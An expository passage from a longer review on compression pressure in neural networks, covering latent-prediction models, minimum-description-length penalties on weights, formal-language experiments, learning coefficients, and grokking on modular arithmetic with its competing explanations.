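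The scores varied across physical properties. On IntPhys, a smaller V-JEPA scored 86% at detecting that objects had vanished, against 51% for untrained networks. It showed no significant advantage on collisions or on solid objects passing through one another. Garrido and colleagues suspect that this is due to the low frame rate and the rarity of such events in the training videos. Predicting that objects will persist is useful but does not require a law of motion, which would matter most for collisions.

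V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of video and can help a robot plan its movements. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out a drawback of the whole JEPA family. Without a decoder, these models can't produce a picture of what a latent state represents.

#### A scaling law from orbits

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Anything*, applied a JEPA to simulated orbits. They analysed the frequencies at which parts of its latent state varied and compared them with each orbit's semi-major axis a. The frequencies followed

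f ∝ a^(−1.4991)

which almost exactly matches the exponent of −3/2 in Kepler's third law.

The result says little about what the network learned. A planet on a closed orbit returns to the same position r and velocity v after each period T. If an encoder E computes its latent state from these, then

z(t + T) = E(r(t + T), v(t + T)) = E(r(t), v(t)) = z(t)

This holds for any encoder, including one with random weights, because the latent state must repeat with the planet's period, and the simulated periods already obey Kepler's law. An untrained network would be the obvious control, but Cui and colleagues report analysing only one run, which they checked against the known law.

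JEPA-Anything also keeps the whole latent space without narrowing it, and divides it into several parts at right angles to one another. This improved prediction in matched comparisons with a standard JEPA. On simulated fluid flow, for instance, it cut the error after six steps from 0.0064 to 0.0040. The improvement comes from organising the latent state, since the method removes none of it.

### Variables that matter later

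A bottleneck keeps what its training task needs, and a later task may need something else. SciNet's collision experiment makes this concrete. A ball on a rotating rod collides with a free ball, and the network has to predict the rod's later position from measurements before the collision and the free ball's path afterwards. With masses and rod length equal to 1, the total angular momentum is

J = ω − v

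where ω is the rod's initial rotation speed and v the free ball's initial speed along one axis. SciNet's single latent variable stored J, which is all that the task requires. Now suppose someone asks for the energy before the collision. With ω = 2 and v = 0, the energy is 2. With ω = 3 and v = 1, and no motion along the other axis, it is 5. In both cases J is 2, so the latent variable is the same and no decoder can tell them apart.

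Recovering the missing variable would require retraining the encoder on data where that variable matters. Training the decoder longer would not help, because processing a signal cannot add information about the target. This is the data processing inequality, which *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) applies to the information bottleneck.

Latent prediction has the same weakness. Discarding a variable that has little effect on the next latent state barely increases the prediction loss, even if that variable becomes decisive when conditions change. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) concludes that predicting latent states is not enough to recover the variables that drive a system, and adds a term that rewards representations for keeping more information. That term works against compression pressure. *Phys-JEPA* (2026) instead ties part of the latent state to measured physical quantities. This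 helps the representation keep those variables, but the researcher must know in advance which ones matter.

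## Penalising description length directly

The most direct form of compression pressure adds L(model), the number of bits needed to describe the network, to the training loss, so that training minimises the two-part code itself. Short contexts and bottlenecks restrict what a network can read or pass along, but they do not limit the length of its description. Penalising that length requires a way to count the bits needed to describe each weight, and a training method that can find networks with short descriptions. The training method has proved much harder to find.

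### The price of a weight

Two common penalties go by the size of the weights. L2, or weight decay, adds up their squares, and L1 adds up their absolute values. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, showed that L2 is a crude way of counting bits. Suppose a sender rounds every weight to the same small step and encodes it using a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ_w. The cost of a weight w in nats is then

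w² / (2σ_w²) + constant

which is the L2 penalty. But because the step is the same for every weight, the formula ignores how precisely the network needs each one.

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) uses a code in which the number of bits a weight takes depends on its precision. The code writes each weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign. A whole number with k binary digits takes 2k + 1 bits, because k ones and a zero come before the digits to show how many there are. The weight 1/10 therefore takes 13 bits: one for the sign, three for the 1 and nine for the 10, which is 1010 in binary. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares 1/10 with 0.02234, which is less than a quarter as large but takes 57 bits under this code because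 it equals 1117/50,000.

| Weight | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | Fraction code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 13 bits |
| 0.02234 | 0.02234 | 0.0005 | 57 bits |
| 127 | 127 | 16,129 | 19 bits |

L1 and L2 both favour 0.02234, which takes the most bits to state. In principle, one tiny weight could hold an entire training set as digits after a row of zeros. Lan and colleagues accept that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, would probably never find such a weight. More plausibly, a network could tune its weights very precisely to match accidental frequencies in a small training set.

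Small weights hold less information if they are rounded to a fixed number of decimal places. With two decimal places, for example, a weight between −0.1 and 0.1 can take only 21 values. But computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which keep about the same number of significant digits at any ordinary size. Weight size and simplicity may still be more closely related than the table suggests, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) equates the two in its title.

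#### Noisy weights

In Hinton and van Camp's own method, the network learns how precise each weight has to be. Each weight has a bell curve Q with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the network has to predict well with weights drawn at random from these curves. A wide curve means the weight's exact value hardly matters.

A noisy weight takes fewer bits to send than a precise one, as an argument known as "bits back" shows. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the idea to work by Wallace in 1990. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick an exact value w from Q, the noisy weight's probability curve, then encodes w with a curve P that both sides agreed on beforehand. The receiver decodes the weights and the data, then runs the same training algorithm to obtain Q. From Q and w, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender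 used. Those bits could have carried another message, so they are subtracted from the message length. The net length is log Q(w)/P(w), and its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two curves.

If P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight whose curve has mean 0.5 takes 2.8 bits to send if its standard deviation σ is 0.1, and 9.4 bits if σ is 0.001. A weight whose curve matches P takes no bits, because the receiver can draw it at random from P. Alemi and colleagues later applied the same formula for description length to latent variables.

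Hinton and van Camp tried this on predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements each. Their network had 521 weights and only 105 training examples. They measured its squared error on new molecules relative to the error from always guessing the average. This relative error was 0.967 without any penalty, 0.317 with carefully tuned weight decay, and 0.286 with noisy weights. Some of the improvement over weight decay may come from increasing the penalty gradually, from 5% to 100% of its full strength. Weight decay that was also increased gradually reached 0.291, but only when they chose its strength using the test data.

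Hinton and van Camp phased in the penalty because applying it in full from the start ruined training. The network quickly made all its weights equal, predicted the average every time, and got stuck there. Yet this network had the shortest total description of any they found, which they called a serious embarrassment for the MDL principle or for their way of describing weights. The small dataset is part of the explanation. Cutting the relative error on 105 examples from 1 to 0.286 saves only about 95 bits, or less than a fifth of a bit per weight.

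Their method worked only for simple network designs, but *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* later extended it to most others. Researchers now call this kind of penalty variational. Finzi and colleagues estimated a network's description length without measuring each weight separately, by counting the bits needed to train a receiver's copy of the network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this approach by proving that the excess length of such a step-by-step code is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights.

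### Six formal languages

Abudy and colleagues tested whether a description-length penalty favours the generative law over an approximation of it. They used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules:

- aⁿbⁿ, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's
- aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the same with three letters
- Dyck-1, correctly matched parentheses
- Dyck-2, correctly matched parentheses and square brackets
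- Arithmetic, nested sums of ones such as ((1+1)+1)
- Toy-English, sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep"

A recurrent network reads each string one symbol at a time and predicts the probability of each possible next symbol. For every language, the researchers had a network that gives exactly the right probabilities. Earlier searches had found four of these networks, and the researchers built the other two by hand.

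The fraction code rules out gradient descent, because a tiny change to a weight can greatly change its code length. Moving a weight from 0.1 to 0.1001 raises its code length from 13 bits to 51. The researchers therefore used a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes a population of networks and keeps the ones that score better. It could change weights, add or remove units and connections, and swap activation functions. Each run had 250,000 networks and lasted up to 25,000 generations or 48 hours. The starting population contained one perfect network among random ones, so the experiment tested whether the search would keep a perfect solution under each objective, not whether it could discover one.

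The table shows how far each selected network's description of the test strings exceeded the theoretical minimum.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Arithmetic | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Toy-English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

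MDL came closest to the minimum on all six. The Arithmetic score can fall below zero because the test set is finite. The other objectives selected networks that encoded the training strings in fewer bits than the perfect network did, a clear sign of overfitting. Those networks were also much larger, even though the researchers capped the unpenalised networks at three times the perfect network's size.

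But MDL did not always keep the perfect network. For Dyck-2 it replaced a 579-bit perfect network with a 327-bit imperfect one, which needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training strings, so the total two-part code was shorter. A later run found a perfect network of 490 bits, still 163 bits longer than the imperfect one. At a saving of 9 bits per training set, this network would give the shorter total code only with about 19 times as much data. As with disturbed orbits, the break-even calculation shows that even an ideal description-length penalty can favour an approximation when data are scarce.

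The exact percentages deserve some caution. Many of the selected networks, including the MDL network for Toy-English, gave zero probability to a symbol that did occur. This would make the score infinite, so the researchers replaced zeros with a tiny probability. The Dyck tests used only strings of up to ten symbols, although training strings could be as long as 200, so they don't measure performance on longer strings.

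#### Keeping the architecture fixed

Part of MDL's advantage came from limiting how far networks could grow. When Abudy and colleagues let only the weights change, the other objectives' gaps above the minimum nearly vanished for aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ and shrank to 1.1–1.3% for Dyck-1. These three languages require only counting. For Toy-English, the gaps remained large at 12.7% for L1, 39.3% for L2 and 38.4% without a penalty, compared with 0.8% for MDL. On Dyck-2, MDL now matched the minimum, while L1 exceeded it by 2.8% and L2 by 11.2%.

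They also ran gradient descent starting from perfect networks for the three counting languages, with L1, L2 or no penalty. All the networks drifted away from the perfect solution. For Dyck-1, the gap grew from 0.8% to 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2, but only to 1.0% without a penalty. The researchers used a single strength for each penalty, and a weaker one might have done less harm. They could not include MDL in this comparison.

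Lan and colleagues' study of aⁿbⁿ shows why a penalty on weight size can push a network away from an exact rule. They built a network by hand that counts perfectly. It uses weights of 127 and 254 to hold its internal switches fully open or shut, because a partly open switch would gradually lose the count. They compared it with the best network from 3,360 training configurations, which had seen strings with n up to 21 and handled every n up to 72 but failed at 73. The two networks had almost the same training loss. Adding a mild L2 penalty raised the perfect network's total loss to about 37,000 and the trained network's to 42, whereas under MDL the perfect network was shorter, at about 3,900 bits against 5,900.

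This comparison depends on the fraction code, which gives round numbers short descriptions, and the researchers had chosen a round number for their large weights. Another code could give a different ranking. But in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), transformers trained by ordinary means also handled longer inputs worse with weight decay than without it, while dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, helped.

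#### Starting from random networks

Minimising description length can also produce networks that follow exact rules, at least small ones. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) ran a similar genetic search from 125,000 random networks. On six tasks, including aⁿbⁿ, Dyck-1 and binary addition, it found networks small enough that the researchers could prove them correct for inputs of any length. The amount of data mattered here too. The best Dyck-1 network was 69.9% accurate with 100 training strings and 100% accurate with 500. So the search can find a law when the law is the shorter description and the network is tiny. Genetic search becomes impractical for large networks because they have far too many weights to change at random.

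### Parity and the problem of search

To train a transformer by gradient descent with a description-length penalty, the penalty must be smooth. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves that "asymptotically optimal" smooth penalties exist, meaning that as the transformer grows, the minimum of the penalised objective comes within a constant of the length of a universal two-part code. In the limit, such an objective can therefore reward any regularity that a computer program could express.

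The proof treats the transformer as a general-purpose computer. Most of its weights form an interpreter, which is the same for every program, and learnable tokens placed before the input hold the program. A function with a program of |z| bits then has a description length of |z| bits plus a constant for the interpreter. The smooth version uses noisy weights, and its prior (the agreed curve P) has several peaks. Each bit of the program is a weight at −1 or 1, so with a sharp peak at each of those values, describing it takes exactly one bit. The unused space after the program can stay random and adds nothing to the description length. With the single broad curve behind ordinary weight decay, every program bit would take more than one bit to describe.

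The guarantee applies only to the lowest value of the objective, which training may never reach. Parity is a good test because its rule is very short. The task is to say whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s, and the rule is to start from "even" and switch the answer at each 1. The researchers trained 42-layer transformers on 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 digits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 digits. They also used a compiler to turn the rule into transformer weights, which gave them a hand-built starting point.

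| Start | Objective | Model cost | Cost of training answers | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 25 bits | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | With penalty | 2.8 million bits | 240 bits | 100% | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | With penalty | 870 bits | 0 bits | 100% | 100% |

The penalty barely helped the transformer that started from random weights, since guessing would be right about half the time. Listing the 100,000 answers takes 100,000 bits, and this transformer took 28 times as many, so it had not compressed its data at all. The hand-built transformer took less than a hundredth as many. The network that computes the rule therefore scored far better on the objective, but gradient descent never got near it. The result does not show that every network scoring well on the objective would generalise, since nobody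 searched for a better-scoring one that fails on long strings.

To find out what went wrong, they studied a much smaller network that only had to copy four binary digits. A hand-built solution had a total description length of about 99 bits, while the best result from a random start had one of 337. The hand-built weights take just three values (20, 0 and −10), so a prior with three sharp peaks can encode them in few bits. In the trained network, the peaks of the prior had merged into a single broad one. They give this collapse as a possible cause of the failure.

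The collapse could sustain itself. Random starting weights are spread out, so one broad peak describes them best. With only one broad peak, moving a weight to exactly 20 or 0 does not particularly shorten the description, so nothing pushes the weights to gather at a few values, and the peaks cannot separate until they do.

The strength of the penalty also caused problems. At full strength, the small network's weights took under 3 bits to describe, but it was only 54% accurate, much like Hinton and van Camp's unsuccessful network. At a hundredth of full strength, it was fully accurate, but its weights took 224 bits to describe. The hand-built network achieved a better value of the objective than any trained network, so the objective was not at fault in this case. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that sets the size and direction of each training step, did not help with parity either. Plain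 stochastic gradient descent did worse than the more adaptive Adam and could not fit the training strings.

### Solving puzzles one at a time

Gradient descent has had some success with a description-length objective on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured input and output grids linked by a hidden rule, and the solver has to produce the output for a new input grid. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) trained a new network for each puzzle, using only that puzzle as data. Their method, CompressARC, won third place in the 2025 ARC Prize paper awards (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

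The network has about 76,000 weights and turns a set of random numbers z into a complete set of grids, including the missing one. Its loss is roughly

KL[distribution of z ‖ standard bell curve] − log p(known grids)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state z, by the same argument as for noisy weights. The second is the number of bits needed to correct the network's errors on the grids that the puzzle provides. The missing output grid adds nothing to the loss, whatever the network puts there. The hope is that the shortest description of the known grids uses the hidden rule, and that the same rule then produces the correct missing grid.

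CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, taking about 20 minutes and up to two guesses per puzzle. A more conventional network, also trained on each puzzle alone, solved 0.75% of the evaluation set. OpenAI's o3, a large model trained on internet text, scored 87.5% on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024.

The comparison with the conventional network does not isolate the effect of compression, because Liao and Gu designed their network around these puzzles and used the training puzzles to improve the design. They gave it operations for shifting shapes and extending lines, and made it treat all colours alike, and all rotations and reflections alike. A search through hand-written rules, with no neural network, solved 40% of another set of puzzles, so well-chosen building blocks can solve many puzzles on their own.

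The loss also leaves out the weights. Even at one bit each, they would add 76,000 bits per puzzle, enough to write out 57 grids of 20 by 20 cells in ten colours. CompressARC therefore penalises the information in z but not the full description of the network, which makes it closer to the bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues than to a penalty on L(model).

In the puzzle "Color the Boxes", lines divide a grid into boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on whether it lies above, below, left or right of the centre. CompressARC stores z in 18 separate parts. Under this pressure, the information in 14 of them fell to zero during training. Of the four that remained, one held a table matching directions to colours, and two held the positions of the dividing lines. In some repeated runs, the information in one of these four also fell to zero, and the network then usually failed to find the right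 answer. This suggests the network was using the stored rule, though editing the table directly would be a stronger test.

CompressARC may have avoided the problem that Hinton and van Camp ran into partly because of how its training began. Each part of z starts with room for about 10,000 nats, far more than it needs. The network learns to reproduce the known grids almost at once, and over the rest of training the penalty removes information that the network can do without. Liao and Gu also found it useful to give errors in the grids more weight than the penalty on z, so they did not minimise the exact description length either.

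### Redundant weights

Researchers can also measure the description length of networks trained in the ordinary way. By the rule from Grünwald and Roos, d parameters fitted to n observations take about (d/2) log₂ n bits, because the observations determine each parameter only to within about 1/√n. The rule overstates the description length of a neural network because many of the weights are redundant. For instance, if the weight leading out of a unit is zero, the weights leading into it have no effect and need no bits.

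Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models with this kind of redundancy. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used it to extend the MDL principle to neural networks. Let V(ε) be the fraction of all weight settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest. Picking out a region of that size takes −log₂ V(ε) bits, so a solution that occupies a large region is cheap to state. For small ε the fraction shrinks roughly as

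V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and with n observations the appropriate tolerance is about 1/n. The cost of the model is therefore about λ log₂ n bits, plus smaller terms. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. In a simple model it equals d/2, and in a model with redundant weights it is lower.

Three cases with two weights each show the difference. The first column gives the amount by which the loss exceeds its lowest value.

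| Excess loss | λ | Approximate cost for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 20 bits |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 10 bits |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 5 bits |

In the first case, both weights must be accurate. In the second, w₂ has no effect, so the description length halves. In the third, either weight can take any value as long as the other is zero, and the description length halves again. All three models have two weights, so counting weights would give them the same description length.

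Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. Urdshals and colleagues instead estimate a local version, the local learning coefficient, for the region around a trained network's weights w*. They sample nearby weight settings w, favouring those with low loss L, and compute

λ̂ = nβ (average of L(w) − L(w*))

where β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If the loss hardly rises as the weights move around, the network has a lot of redundancy and λ̂ is low.

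They compared these estimates with a direct test of compression on Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training, using models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded each model's weights to a small set of evenly spaced values and looked for the fewest values that kept the loss within 0.5 of the original. Models with a higher estimated coefficient needed more values, and the relation was close to linear over a large part of training, with an R² of about 0.98.

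The coefficient rose during training, so these models became harder to compress as they learned. Models that keep learning more about their text would be expected to show this rise whether they learn general rules or individual facts, and the coefficient does not distinguish the two. The estimates also depend on the settings of the sampling procedure, and no independent calculation of the true value exists for large transformers. Urdshals and colleagues used the coefficient only to measure networks and did not train any network to reduce it.

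## Weight decay and delayed generalisation on algorithmic tasks

Weight decay, the penalty on squared weights, is a crude measure of description length, but it is easy to use with gradient descent. It pushed networks away from exact rules on formal languages, but it often helps them find the rule behind small arithmetic tables, sometimes long after they have memorised their training data.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this delay in *Grokking*. Their tasks used modular arithmetic. Modulo 7, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 5 + 4 = 2. The researchers trained transformers with about 400,000 weights on part of a table of results modulo 97 and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn how the numbers relate only from the table.

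In the best-known run, the operation was division and the network trained on half of the table. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half it barely improved until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly everything right. Power and colleagues called this late move from memorising to generalising "grokking". With the rule x³ + xy² + y, networks memorised as much as 95% of the table but did not generalise in the time allowed.

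Weight decay helped more than anything else Power and colleagues tried, cutting the data needed by more than half compared with most alternatives. But the million-step run used no weight decay. Pulling the weights toward their random starting values instead of toward zero also helped, though somewhat less. They concluded that the benefit of small weights explains only part of why weight decay helps.

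### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how such a network adds in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The method it learned is easier to follow with numbers modulo 7.

Place the seven numbers evenly around a circle, so that each is w = 360°/7 ≈ 51.4° from the next. To add a = 5 and b = 4:

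1. Look up the cosine and sine of each number's angle. The number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the total angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

   The total is 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2.
3. Give each possible answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

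   This is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

The wrap-around from 6 to 0 needs no special treatment, because angles repeat after a full turn.

With a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, which score 0.998 modulo 113. The network therefore repeats the calculation for several whole numbers k, called frequencies, multiplying the angles by k each time, and adds up the scores. The table shows the effect of a second frequency on 5 + 4 modulo 7.

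| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 1 and k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When they removed the parts of its activations that carried these frequencies into the output, it did worse than guessing. When they kept only those parts, its loss fell by half. Both interventions and readings of its activations therefore support the conclusion that the network has a mechanistic representation of modular addition. Every network that generalised with weight decay used some version of the method, though the frequencies varied. The tests covered only new pairings of the 113 numbers used in training.

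Knowing the frequencies also let the researchers work out when the rule appeared. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network fitted its training data without using these frequencies. Over the next 8,000 epochs, removing them damaged its training answers more and more, so it was gradually coming to rely on the rule. Test accuracy hardly changed during this period, then jumped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 as the network lost what it had memorised.

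### Why memorising takes more weight

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why weight decay would favour the rule. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one computation. Suppose a network contains one circuit that memorises and another that computes the rule, and both get every training example right. Raising the score of the right answers still lowers the loss, because it makes the predictions more confident. Higher scores need larger weights, though, and training minimises

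prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α is the strength of the weight decay. The more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces a given score with smaller weights, therefore tends to grow at the expense of the other.

A toy example shows how this depends on the amount of data. Suppose the network memorises by giving each training example its own unit, which responds to that example alone. If u is the weight into the unit and v the weight out of it, the unit adds s = uv to the score of the right answer. The smallest possible sum of squares is 2s, when u and v are equal. Memorising D examples therefore takes squared weights of 2sD. Suppose also that a circuit for the rule takes 2,000s, however many examples there are. The two are equal when

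2s × D = 2,000s, so D = 1,000

| Training examples | Squared weights to memorise | Squared weights for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000s | 2,000s |
| 1,000 | 2,000s | 2,000s |
| 1,500 | 3,000s | 2,000s |

Varma and colleagues call the break-even point the critical dataset size. It works like the break-even number of orbits, with squared weights in place of bits. The weight decay strength α multiplies both sides and cancels, so increasing it should speed up the change without moving the critical size.

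Efficiency explains which circuit the network ends up using, but the delay also requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than it memorises. Varma and colleagues tested this by simulating two competing circuits, one for the rule and one for memorisation. They saw grokking when the rule circuit was more efficient but slower to learn. When the network learned both circuits at the same speed, it generalised without a delay, and when the rule circuit was less efficient, it never generalised.

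They then measured efficiency in real networks. To get networks that could only memorise, they trained on random answers. To get networks that used only the rule, they trained on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the output came from the trigonometric method. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same score, while the others needed weights of about the same size throughout. The results varied a lot between random starts, and the most efficient memorising circuits were more efficient than some of the circuits for the rule.

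### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the theory is right, a network should lose the rule when its dataset shrinks below the critical size. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the whole table modulo 113 and continued training them on only 390 to 1,494 of the 12,769 pairs. The networks already got these pairs right, so nothing in the new data contradicted the rule. With the smallest datasets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this ungrokking. As they had predicted, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy.

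Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that networks trained on about 840 pairs modulo 53 generalised with a weight decay of 5 but not with a weight decay of 1. This fits the theory less easily, since the two are consistent only if the networks with weaker decay would have generalised with more training.

Ungrokking shows that the same pressure that helps networks find a law can also remove one they have already learned. Weight decay favours whichever solution needs smaller weights, and with few examples that solution is memorisation. Similarly, a true description-length penalty replaced a perfect network for matched brackets with a shorter, imperfect one.

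Near the critical size, a network might also end up using both circuits. In the toy example, the squared weights are proportional to the score, so the network would use only the circuit that needs smaller squared weights for the same score. If the squared weights rose faster than the score, a mixture of the two circuits would have the smallest total. Varma and colleagues show that either outcome is possible in their model, so they did not know in advance which they would find.

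Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random starts on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six ended with middling test accuracy long after memorising their data, which the researchers call semi-grokking. One of these reached 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy only temporarily. One network trained on 1,532 pairs reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%.

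These experiments also show that the critical size can vary. Some ungrokking networks settled near 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network trained from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to match that. Varma and colleagues accept that the concept is oversimplified, because the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

### How complexity changes during training

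The efficiency theory concerns squared weights, not bits, so it does not by itself show that a network's description gets shorter. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured description length more directly by compressing networks as far as they could without changing the training loss much.

They first exploit redundancy within each weight matrix by rewriting it as a sum of a few simple patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. For example, in the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, the combined matrix from the 512 hidden units to the 113 possible answers contains 57,856 numbers. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce it almost exactly with only 10 × (113 + 512) = 6,250 numbers.

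DeMoss and colleagues then round the remaining numbers to multiples of a fixed step and compress the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor. A search program tries different numbers of patterns and step sizes, and keeps the smallest file for which the training loss changes by less than a set tolerance, usually 1. A tolerance of 1 is generous, since it would let the probability of a right answer fall from 1 to about 0.37. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those made by compressing the weights directly.

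They tracked this measure while networks learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. The pattern held for other tolerances. In control networks trained without regularisation (weight decay or a similar constraint), complexity rose and stayed high, and the networks never generalised.

However, measuring with rounding and bzip2 alone showed no such fall in the networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction.

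DeMoss and colleagues also turned the idea into a penalty. Let pᵢ be the strength of the i-th pattern in a weight matrix, divided by the total strength of all its patterns. The spectral entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and e^H is roughly the number of patterns the matrix uses. If ten patterns are equally strong, e^H is 10, and if one pattern dominates, it is close to 1. Unlike the size of a compressed file, H changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it.

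Networks trained with the spectral penalty grokked and were more compressible than networks trained with weight decay alone. But they were also trained with weight decay and with random noise added to their weights, so the experiment does not show how much the penalty contributed. The networks were also too large, even when compressed, to guarantee good test results. In the bound that DeMoss and colleagues use, test error is at most the training error plus roughly √(K/2n), where K is the network's compressed size in bits and n is the number of examples. For addition, with about 2,550 examples, the bound is informative only if K is below about 5,100 bits (640 bytes), and every network was larger than that.

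Other measures of complexity also fall when networks grok. In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) estimate how many separate linear functions a network effectively combines. This number fell between memorising and generalising, and it followed the test loss more closely than the size of the weights did. But on a task that combined two five-digit binary numbers, it rose again for a while after the network had generalised. The researchers suspect the network briefly switched to a longer version of the rule, which handled the digit pairs 0,1 and 1,0 separately.

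In another paper called *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar fall in a much larger, 48-layer transformer. By the end of training, they could bypass the attention heads in its middle layers with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Does compression cause generalisation?

These measurements show that compression accompanies generalisation, but they don't establish that compression is the cause. Something else in training could produce both, or the network could find the rule first and become simpler afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents circuit efficiency under weight decay as an explanation of grokking, but several experiments have complicated the causal claim.

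The most important of them concerns networks trained without weight decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding errors often stop these networks from learning. A network usually turns its scores zᵢ into probabilities with the softmax function,

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

After a network has memorised its data, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, which doesn't change its answers. Suppose the right answer modulo 113 scores 25 points higher than each of the others. In the softmax sum, the other 112 terms together are about 0.0000000016 times the right answer's term. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so the computer rounds the probability of the right answer to exactly 1. The loss for that example becomes zero, and so does the part of the gradient that would raise the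 right answer's score.

Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. Without regularisation, networks using ordinary softmax did no better than guessing on addition modulo 113 when trained on 40% of the pairs. Networks using the new function grokked the task, also without regularisation, and their weights grew substantially as they did so. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites an earlier case in which a network's weights grew as it generalised on modular addition without weight decay. Grokking therefore does not require the weights to shrink.

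The researchers also removed the part of each training update that only scales up the existing weights. With this change, a transformer learned subtraction perfectly within 400 steps, without memorising first. They argue that weight decay helps mainly by keeping the scores from growing too large. If so, some unregularised controls in earlier studies, possibly including those of DeMoss and colleagues, may have failed because of rounding errors rather than a lack of compression pressure.

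Growing weights do not rule out compression, however. Doubling every weight in a simple network changes the size of its scores but not its answers, and barely increases the number of bits needed to describe the network. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may favour efficient circuits even without weight decay. Measuring the compressed size of the networks that generalised with growing weights would help settle whether they compressed.

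Prieto and colleagues' results offer some support for a different compression pressure. They encoded each of the 113 numbers as a random string of 14 binary digits, instead of using the usual input with a separate position for each number. Memorising became harder, and the networks generalised without weight decay and without a delay.

#### Learning from another network

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report another case of grokking with growing weights. They trained a teacher network until it grokked arithmetic modulo 113, then trained a student on arithmetic modulo 107, partly by having it match the teacher's output probabilities. The student generalised from 20% of its table, while networks without a teacher failed to generalise from that much data, whether or not they used weight decay. Students trained without weight decay generalised even though their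 weights kept growing.

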